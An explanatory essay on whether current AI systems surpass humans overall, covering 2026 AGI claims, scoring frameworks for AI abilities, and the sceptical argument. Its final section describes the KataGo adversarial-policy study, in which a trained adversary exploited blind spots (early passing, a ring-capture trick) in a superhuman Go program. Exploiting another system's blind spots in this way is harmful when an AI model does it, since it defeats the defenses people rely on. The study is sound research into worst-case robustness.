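# Can current AI systems surpass humans overall?

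## What does it mean to say that AI surpasses humans overall?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with human-level ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A chess engine is not AGI because it can defeat any grandmaster but do nothing else. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, are harder to classify. They write software, draft contracts, work on mathematics and answer medical questions, and some industry leaders now claim that AGI is here. Critics reply that AI can be very good at many things without surpassing people overall. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "overall" to refer to different comparisons.

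### The dispute of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, relays a report that Brockman described AGI at the briefing as a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether the announcement was a formal declaration of AGI, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggers anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and is now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler thinks it has become a marketing term. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman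 said he expected to cross "most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one, but did not commit to which.

Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train Astra, posted "AGI has arrived" on X without qualification. He did not define AGI, though he had offered two definitions before. HotNews' *„Inteligența artificială generală a sosit”* recalls that in 2023 he described it as software that could pass tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level. By March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, he took it to be the ability to create a $1 billion company. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. In the March remark, Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, which prompted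 Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, to point out that the term has no universally accepted definition.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, answered the September post within hours. In remarks reproduced in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, he wrote that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post felt like "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He added that Astra still falls short by conventional definitions.

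Marcus also asked about the money involved. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that the 400,000 chips Huang promised in the same post represent revenue Nvidia has not yet booked. These financial interests are a good reason to give little weight to Huang's word, but, as The Next Web concedes, they are not evidence about Astra either way. The complaint about the missing definition is more serious, because without a definition nobody can say what would count as evidence against the claim.

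The AGI Society, which has a conference and a journal on AGI, examined Brockman's and Huang's claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. Many tests have been proposed. A machine passes Alan Turing's imitation game if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. To pass Nils Nilsson's employment test, it has to do the jobs that people earn a living by, and to pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test, it has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. These tests can give different results for the same system, since one with no body could do very well at conversation but could not make the coffee.

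People who mean different things by "AGI" will go on disagreeing about whether it has arrived, whatever the machine does. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an essay on a Chinese technology site, argues that the disagreement would stop if a model had really crossed the line, but that seems wrong. In August 2025, the consultancy Forrester defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building tools. Its report *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies those criteria to Astra and concludes that AGI is here. Marcus considered the same model and reached the opposite verdict.

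### How such a system is built

Astra and its competitors are large language models. Each is a neural network, a mathematical function with an enormous number of adjustable values called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers feed the network existing text, and often images, cut into units called tokens (often a word or part of a word). The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual penalty for a poor prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Repeating this process over a vast body of text produces a model that can plausibly continue almost any document.

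After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that has to pass a set of checks, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Unlike pretraining, which rewards resemblance to what people have written, reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right, even by a method no one has written down.

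A finished model only turns input into output. To make it do work, developers connect it to tools such as a web browser or a code editor and run it in a loop, so that it can take a step, see the result and take another. A model in such a loop is called an agent. The software around it is called the harness, which supplies the tools, controls what the model sees and carries out its actions. The harness also holds much of the memory. Brockman told Stratechery that letting a model write notes to itself in a scratchpad "just goes unreasonably far".

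Astra's most quoted result shows how much a score can depend on the harness, the software that surrounds the model. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark requires an agent to explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. With the same weights, it scored 99.9% in another harness, which AGI Society explains preserves the model's reasoning state between requests. How good Astra is therefore depends on the harness, and ARC Prize did not claim that either score amounts to AGI.

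Benchmarks are also often used to compare AI systems with one another. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, the headline comparison was with a rival model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that, by OpenAI's figures, Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of assignments with several steps. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. Such a lead may help a buyer choose between the models, but it does not show how either compares with a person.

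### Better than whom, and at what?

The lowest standard is to surpass a typical adult. A definition that Roytburg calls widely cited sets a slightly higher one, the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and some researchers have turned it into a numerical AGI score. AI now easily outperforms such an adult on written exams in law or biology. But the definition also includes versatility, and even typical adults are very versatile, in ways that exams mostly don't cover.

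A harder standard is to match a competent expert in every field. A good cardiologist would usually make a poor tax lawyer, so a system that met this standard would have a combination of abilities that no person has ever had. It would still be worse at cardiology than the leading cardiologist. An even harder standard is to beat the best person in each field. People switch between these standards without noticing, often within a paragraph.

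AI can also be compared with humanity working together, and a February 2026 article in The Conversation argues that this is the comparison that counts. Scientific discovery depends on shared methods, peer review and institutions, language developed over thousands of years of social life, and groups can outperform their most capable members. On this view, comparing an AI system with one isolated person is a category error.

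This is right about where human achievement comes from, but as a bar for "surpassing humans" it is one that no individual human clears either. Even Albert Einstein did not surpass humanity working together. An employer deciding whether to give a task to a person or a model is comparing individuals, and reasonably so. If the human side may bring its libraries, colleagues and institutions, then in fairness the machine side should presumably get many copies running at once, with tools and shared notes. The Conversation's article says this would not help, since AI systems "process information in isolation". That description fits a chatbot answering a single question much better than it fits current practice. Axios reports, for example, that OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training. Humanity also now uses AI every day in its collective work, so it is no longer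 obvious which side of the comparison the joint product belongs to.

The comparison must also specify which AI system it is about. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, Astra helped to formalize and check the proof, but a different and more capable internal model generated it. AGI Society rightly concludes that when abilities are spread over several systems, no single system can be credited with all of them.

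OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. HotNews remarks that this covers less than all cognitive tasks. However, economically valuable work also includes physical work, such as plumbing and nursing, and many cognitive tasks are unpaid, such as learning a new card game in an evening. 虎嗅网 lists other measures: François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, looks at how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind at a profile of separate cognitive abilities, and Anthropic at how much a system speeds up research. A model could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

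The widest scope is everything people do, including being a friend or being accountable for a decision. "Surpass" becomes harder to apply here, because much of what people are to each other can't be scored as a performance. Brockman himself told Stratechery that people are valuable for more than the tasks they can do, and even a very strong claim about AI's abilities does not contradict that.

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by how well they perform and over how wide a range of tasks. It has five performance grades. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" means better than everyone. A system is also either narrow or general, where "general" means covering a wide range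 of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A general system earns a grade by reaching it on most of these tasks, so a Competent AGI may be superhuman at some and poor at others. In 2023 the paper rated the chess program Stockfish as Superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as Emerging but general.

A system that is both general and Superhuman is artificial superintelligence, and distinguishing it from AGI clears up much confusion. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could take on an open-ended range of requests. By contrast, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Agüera y Arcas thinks many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence. Forrester's analysts make the same criticism of Marcus, saying that several of the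 ten criteria he drew up with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage look more like superintelligence than AGI. They have a point, because one criterion is writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could do.

A system can also be an AGI without surpassing humans overall. Suppose Huang is right and Astra is an AGI, in the sense of being Competent and general. If it were at the bottom of the Competent grade, about half of all skilled adults would still do better than Astra at a typical task in their own field. That would be a remarkable machine, but "surpasses humans overall" most naturally means that a single system, with ordinary tools, does better than skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

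### The sceptical argument

Most critics go further than asking for a definition. They hold that systems of this kind are the wrong sort of thing to surpass people, and the reasons they give fit together into one argument:

1. Success in narrow tasks does not show general superiority.
2. What AI systems know is documented, public information.
3. They predict patterns, and predicting patterns is not understanding.
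4. They have no motivation. They want nothing.
5. Therefore they cannot surpass humans overall.

Much of this argument appears in The Conversation's article, which describes AI as impressive on "narrow benchmarks", trained on a thin slice of human knowledge, limited to statistical patterns and without intentions. Other critics rely mainly on a single step. Each step combines a claim about what the systems are like with a claim about why that should matter to the conclusion, and a reader can accept either claim without the other.

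Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports Marcus's view that good results on particular benchmarks do not by themselves show that a system can cope generally. He is surely right about that. It is less clear that Astra's successes are narrow, since they span mathematics, programming, science and the use of ordinary office software, whereas a chess engine only plays chess. Even if they were narrow, the scores would fail to prove general superiority without disproving it. Marcus was careful about this distinction on the day of the launch. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the ARC-AGI result "great and impressive", denied that it was proof of AGI, and said he suspected that open-ended real-world tasks would bring loads of problems, which is a prediction that can be checked.

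Language figures lend some support to the premise about public information. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, according to The Conversation, while people speak more than 7,000. This counts against AI overall only if the missing knowledge is necessary for surpassing people and AI systems can't obtain it or make up for it. People can be experts even though each person's knowledge covers a far smaller share of the whole than these systems cover.

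Marcus and two colleagues use the slogan "Statistical approximation ≠ general intelligence" in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, their reply to a *Nature* comment in which Chen and colleagues declared that AGI was already here. The claim that AI systems lack understanding can mean two things. If understanding is whatever lets someone handle a new situation correctly, a system without it will certainly fall short, but the way to find out whether a system has it is to present new situations and watch. If understanding is a conscious grasp of what the words are about, the systems may well lack it, but then the sceptic has to explain why this would ever affect the quality of the work. Also, "they predict patterns" does not fully describe a model that has been through reinforcement learning as well.

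The argument about motivation depends almost entirely on whether motivation is relevant to the question being asked. In *Money for nothing*, a column for the news site IT-Online written with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, Buck (2026) gives the example of a toddler who escapes from a high chair when vegetables arrive. The child chooses a goal, makes a plan and carries it out against larger opponents. Buck accepts that Astra outscores most of humanity on benchmarks, but argues that a mind that "cannot want, and cannot refuse" does not have general intelligence, however much it can do. This claim is close to a definition, so no achievement could refute it, and it has little bearing on whether a machine can do a lawyer's work better than a lawyer. A more serious version, which is empirical and could be true, is that a system without drives of its own will fail at actual tasks because it gives up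 early or never notices what is worth doing.

Even if every premise is granted, the argument moves from what AI systems do not do or have to what they cannot do. That step requires a further claim, that the defect comes from how people build these systems and that no additional training, memory or tools would remove it. Recent history gives some reason for caution about this claim. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, in the spring of 2026, frontier models scored about 1% on it, by Forrester's account. It was true then that language models did not master unfamiliar games, but a sceptic who concluded that they could not would have been wrong by September. A milder version of this mistake appears in The Conversation's article, which moves from "there is no evidence" that machines can take part in collective and embodied thinking to the conclusion that the idea of their surpassing people is mostly hype.

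It doesn't follow from this that every remaining gap will close because one did. Rapid improvement on a single benchmark is itself a narrow success. A sceptic can still argue that AI cannot do something, as long as they specify which systems they mean. Brockman regards it as a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its weights or in a scratchpad. A critic who holds that language models are incapable of lasting learning has to decide whether the scratchpad counts as part of the model. If it doesn't, the claim may well be correct, but only about a bare network with fixed weights, which hardly anyone now uses on its own for serious work. If it does, the critic has to show that no arrangement of models, notes and tools would be enough, which is much harder.

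## How can an uneven set of abilities be compared with a person's?

GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, could solve calculus problems but could not remember a conversation from the previous day. Researchers call a profile like this "jagged" because it is very strong in some areas and far below human level in others. Deciding whether such a system is better than a person overall requires a rule for combining its abilities, and two reasonable rules can lead to opposite conclusions. The decathlon solves the same problem with a points table that all the competitors accept, but no such table exists for minds.

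*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim met only the definitions based on task performance. It failed those based on human psychological tests, learning efficiency, or a ladder of capability levels, and the evidence about replaced labour needed for economic definitions was missing. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so this is more an illustration than a test.

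### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score minds by adding up points for their abilities. Its 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Gary Marcus. The paper takes the well-educated adult as its standard and uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities to turn that standard into a numerical score.

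The theory rests on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at remembering word lists also tend to be good at remembering stories, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

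Hendrycks and colleagues adapt this scheme into ten components, each worth 10% of the total, and divide each component's points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for working out what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adapting to an unstated rule. The scores were as follows.

| Component (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
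|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability with several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip under several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarize the ending of a draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
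| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. GPT-4 also scored zero in reasoning, vision and hearing. Some of GPT-5's middling scores include zeros for specific skills. Its four points for retrieval are all for fluency, and it earned none of the four available for avoiding made-up facts. Its four points for vision include none for visual reasoning.

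The paper specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so anyone can write suitable questions and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the test, but it also means two graders can reach different totals.

These figures date from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seem to be no official scores for 2026 models. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published in November, still uses the scores from the original tables. The 57% figure is therefore an older model's score and does not measure GPT-6 Astra's progress towards AGI.

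Even equal weights favor some abilities over others. Three of the ten components (general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) mostly cover what people learn at school, and GPT-5 gets 29 of its 57 points from them. If these three counted as one of eight equally weighted components, its score would be 47%. The choice of components also matters. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* compares the ten components with a standard list of 16 broad human abilities, which also includes smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out physical abilities because they want to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

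A more basic limit is that the score stops at human level. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that could prove new theorems would score no higher in that subject. The score can therefore show that a machine matches people, but not that it surpasses them. The human standard is also rather high. According to the paper, 100% describes a highly proficient person who has mastered every component, which is more than a college degree requires, so presumably many well-educated adults would fall short of it.

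### How the rule can pick the winner

Adding up points assumes that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, drops this assumption and replaces the ordinary average with a whole family of averages, the generalized mean:

AGI_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities, s_i is the score on ability i, from 0 to 100, and p is a number that the evaluator must choose. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so its limit is used there instead. This limit is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches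 the lowest score.

Suppose one system scores 90 on eight abilities, 50 on another and 10 on the last, while a second system scores 70 on all ten.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 78 | 70 | Uneven |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | about 68 | 70 | Even |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | about 48 | 70 | Even |
| Lowest score (p → −∞) | 10 | 70 | Even |

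Each system stays the same from row to row. The lead switches when p drops to about 0.13, and the data give no basis for choosing a p above or below that.

The way to combine a system's scores should depend on what happens to the tasks it does badly. If an employer can pass those tasks to somebody else, a weakness matters little and something like the arithmetic mean is sensible. If the system has to work alone for months, one missing ability may make all its work useless, and a stricter rule is better. Fourati thinks that general intelligence as such requires the stricter approach, because human abilities depend on one another and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its worst component, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% but a zero for memory storage would have a kind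 of amnesia.

A strict rule has implausible implications for people. A blind person would score very low on visual processing, and any rule with p at or below zero would turn a true zero there into a zero overall. Yet Leonhard Euler kept producing mathematics at an extraordinary rate after he lost his sight, and nobody thinks his general intelligence vanished. So weakest-link reasoning seems right for some abilities and wrong for others. It is much more plausible for memory than for vision, and a formula that treats all ten components alike cannot reflect that difference.

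GPT-5's overall score for 2025 depends heavily on the choice of p. It is 58 at p = 1 (Fourati uses a slightly earlier figure, not 57), 50 at p = 0.5, 16 at p = 0 and 0 at p = −1. The 16 is an artefact of how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, which makes its geometric mean (p = 0) zero as well. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number, but the result then depends on the number chosen. One a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to 8. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to improvement in memory storage. When Fourati gives a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 a 30 for memory storage and no other improvement, the arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the geometric mean rises to about 55.

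Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1 to avoid choosing a single one. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 and GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports the measure by pointing out that 24 is close to GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were between 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak support, because the share of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard their writers made them. Averaging over p also still involves a choice, since someone had to pick −1 and 1 as the ends of the range. Fourati concedes that no single number can capture general intelligence and recommends reporting the ordinary average alongside the stricter measure.

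### Profiles instead of a total

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten faculties instead of combining abilities into a single total. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, use several of these at once.

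The procedure has three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be ones that cannot have been in its training data, and an independent party should check them. Then a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, which is a lower standard than the one in *A Definition of AGI*. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty and plot the ten percentages side by side, with their uncertainty.

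This fixes a weakness in the earlier work, which measured machines against a well-educated adult without testing any such adults. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing efforts for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Percentiles can also show that a machine is ahead of 99% of people, whereas a ten-point component stops at human level.

A profile can't show whether a system surpasses people overall without a rule for interpreting it. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system which lags behind people in even one of the ten faculties fails to match the generality of human intelligence. This is the lowest-score rule, whereas the older *Levels of AGI* required only that a system meet its standard on most tasks. If "lags behind" means falling below the human median, at least half of all people would fail too, since half of them are below the median on any one faculty. The rule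 is sensible for a machine that is supposed to replace anyone at anything, but as a test of whether a machine has surpassed the typical person, it requires more than the typical person can do.

The two frameworks also disagree about what to compare. *A Definition of AGI* gives speed 10% of the total score, and GPT-5 loses seven of those ten points. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed but don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. The frameworks disagree more about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues think that very long inputs and web searches merely cover up a missing memory, and call such workarounds "capability contortions". Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, and they don't care how it stores information as long as it can keep track of it. A model that writes reliable notes to itself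 could therefore do badly on memory in one framework and well in the other. Burnell and colleagues admit it is awkward that, under their approach, a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

So far the framework is mostly a plan. The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, and there are few good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions, with results due on 1 June 2026. No one seems to have measured an actual model's profile across all ten faculties since then.

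### People and models on one scale

The opposite approach gives each model a single overall score. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes a Capabilities Index that rates models by their results on many benchmarks, adjusted for each benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare two models even if they never took the same test. GPT-4 scores about 126 on this index, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, 162.5. The uncertainty ranges of the last two overlap almost completely.

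A score like 162 is hard for most people to interpret, so the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to a closely related scale, entering published benchmark scores for groups of people as if each group were a model. The average human scored 0.55, a skilled generalist 1.54, a domain expert 2.54, a committee of experts 2.97 and a top performer 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, between the domain expert and the committee. From these scores, the Lab concluded that models overtook average people in late 2022 and experts in 2025, and it projected that they would reach the top performers around October 2027.

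These results cover only technical and scientific benchmarks. The Lab removed 8 of its 38 benchmarks, mainly tests of common sense that people find easy and models have found hard. With all 38 included, the average human implausibly ranks above the experts. This happens because the scale rates a task as difficult if AI systems struggle with it, and crowd workers had done well on many such tasks, while the experts had mostly taken hard science exams. The Lab then estimated the missing scores, which lifted most expert groups back above the average human, though the average human's rank still seemed too high.

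The human data are also sparse, with only two to four scores for most groups. One of the skilled generalist's scores, 40% on difficult mathematics problems, comes from a single computer science student. On the science exam GPQA Diamond, one set of experts scored 81% and another 70%. A commenter on the Lab's post objected that average people and experts are obviously still employable, so models can't have passed them in any ordinary sense. The Lab replied that it claims only that models beat real experts on closed questions with limited time. That is a fair defence of the measurement, but it is no longer a claim about overall ability.

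Whether a single scale is enough depends on whether a common factor lies behind all the scores. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people on a set of tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the corresponding analysis to language models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. For 19 models and five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, one component explained 90% of the variation. Taken at face value, this result means that intelligence is more general, in this statistical sense, in AI systems than in people.

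A correlation between models' scores on different tests may not reflect a single general ability, because later models are better than earlier ones at nearly everything. Similarly, if children between five and fifteen were tested on vocabulary, arithmetic and the long jump, their scores would correlate closely because older children are better at all three, but it would be a mistake to infer a single ability behind vocabulary and jumping. Krakauer makes the same point about release dates and adds that the models learn from overlapping data and that companies work to improve scores on known benchmarks.

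The factor may also be weakening. When Krakauer split the models by period and used four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onward. Companies began to train models to reason at length before answering in September 2024. A second dimension seemed to separate deep search, as in hard mathematics, from broad recall. But the later group has only four models, so these results are only suggestive.

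Even if a single common factor perfectly explained the differences among models, it would not put people on the same scale. Someone who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about where a dropped object ends up, so knowing what a person finds hard tells us a lot about what else they can do. The Policy Lab acknowledges that models routinely reverse this order of difficulty. A single scale built from models is useful for comparing models with each other and for asking whether a model beats chemists at chemistry questions, but it is a poor tool for comparing a model's overall abilities with a person's.

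### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Psychologists use short, artificial tests because the results correlate with other abilities in people. Working memory limits reasoning, so asking someone to put nonsense words in alphabetical order gives some idea of how well they will cope with a new problem. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory with text and zero for on-the-spot reasoning. That combination would be very strange in a person but not in a language model, because the words stay in its input while it works and it doesn't have to hold them in mind as we do. The test may still accurately measure how well a model orders nonsense words, but we can't use the result to predict how it will cope with a new problem, as we would for a person.

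The same doubt applies to high scores generally. Krakauer describes an earlier study of 591 language models, published by Ilić and Gignac in 2024, which also found a strong common factor but concluded that the models showed achievement rather than intelligence. Their abilities looked like crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, with little sign of fluid intelligence, which is the ability to handle new problems. This finding needs rechecking now that Astra has done well in games it had not seen before. The distinction is still useful because a model can score highly on a reasoning test by having seen many similar questions.

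Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why more questions of the same type won't settle this. Good answers about legal texts fit both "general legal reasoning" and "answering questions about a supplied legal text". The two descriptions predict the same results on every test question, but different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that needs up-to-date sources. Something similar happened with commercial legal research tools. Vendors advertised that the tools' design prevented invented facts, but a later evaluation found invented facts in responses to more than 17% of queries.

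Defenders of human-based tests reply that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, so a comparison with people has to start from what people can do. Burnell and colleagues add that they don't assume a machine remembers or reasons as a brain does, because their framework concerns only what a system can accomplish. They expect some human faculties to be irrelevant to machines and point out that some machines have abilities no human has, such as perceiving with laser range-finders. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions that a model may have seen before, or using different questions of the same kind, and checking whether the score drops.

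These replies work better for some results than for others. A system that cannot say today what a user told it yesterday lacks something useful, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to see that. A low score can also mislead if the test is awkward for a machine in a way that doesn't matter in practice, as a few of the speed tests probably are, but it is usually easy to check whether the failure occurs in real use. A high score is harder to interpret, because in a person it is evidence of many things that nobody tested, and in a machine it may not be. To address this, Reynolds favours evidence from the cases one cares about. To find out whether a system can do a solicitor's research, one would give it a sample of the research that solicitors do, under the conditions in which they do it, and have somebody check the memos.

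## Why does superhuman performance at one task say little about others?

Chess programs overtook the best human players around the turn of the century, and Go programs did the same by 2017. Neither achievement made computers better at anything else. This history is the strongest support for the first step of the sceptical argument, that success in narrow tasks does not show general superiority.

### What a Go program learns

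*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attempt to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. KataGo uses both in a tree search, looking at promising moves, the likely replies and the replies to those, and then plays the move that comes out best. It trains by playing against itself. Training adjusts the first output towards the moves that came out best in the search and the second towards the result of the game.

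This process rewards only playing Go well. The network accepts only a Go position as input, so you can't ask KataGo for a chess move or an explanation of its play. Chess programs such as Stockfish differ in their details but are just as limited to chess.

The method used to train a superhuman program can be much more general than the program itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) used one learning method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but the company trained a separate network for each. Success at Go was good evidence that the method would work for chess, but no evidence that the Go network could play chess.

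### A superhuman program with a blind spot

A program may not even be strong in every part of its own game. Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing whenever a pass could affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

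A new adversary, trained against the patched program, exploits a different weakness. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

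| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patched against early passing | None | 100% of 1,048 games |
| Patched against early passing | 4,096 | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| Original | 1 million | 82% of 50 games |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |
| Retrained against the ring trick | 32 | 0% of 50 games |
| Retrained, and the adversary retrained too | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
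| Retrained, and the adversary retrained too | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching more positions helps, but searching ten million would take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, which is too slow to be a practical fix.

The last three rows of the table show an attempt to defend KataGo. In December 2022, its developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring trick was under way, and the existing adversary gradually stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, by about half the original amount, and it regained much of its success with a slightly different version of the trick. They think far more defensive training might eventually make KataGo too difficult to exploit, so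 the weakness may not be permanent.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied its games and used its strategy without computer assistance to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The researcher won even after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would let a human professional beat virtually anyone.

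These results show the difference between average-case strength, which is how well a system does against the opponents it normally meets, and worst-case strength, which is how well it does against an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. KataGo is far better than any person on average, but in its worst case it made mistakes that, according to Wang and colleagues, a human would avoid. It trained against copies of itself, which presumably set this trap too rarely for KataGo to learn how to judge it.

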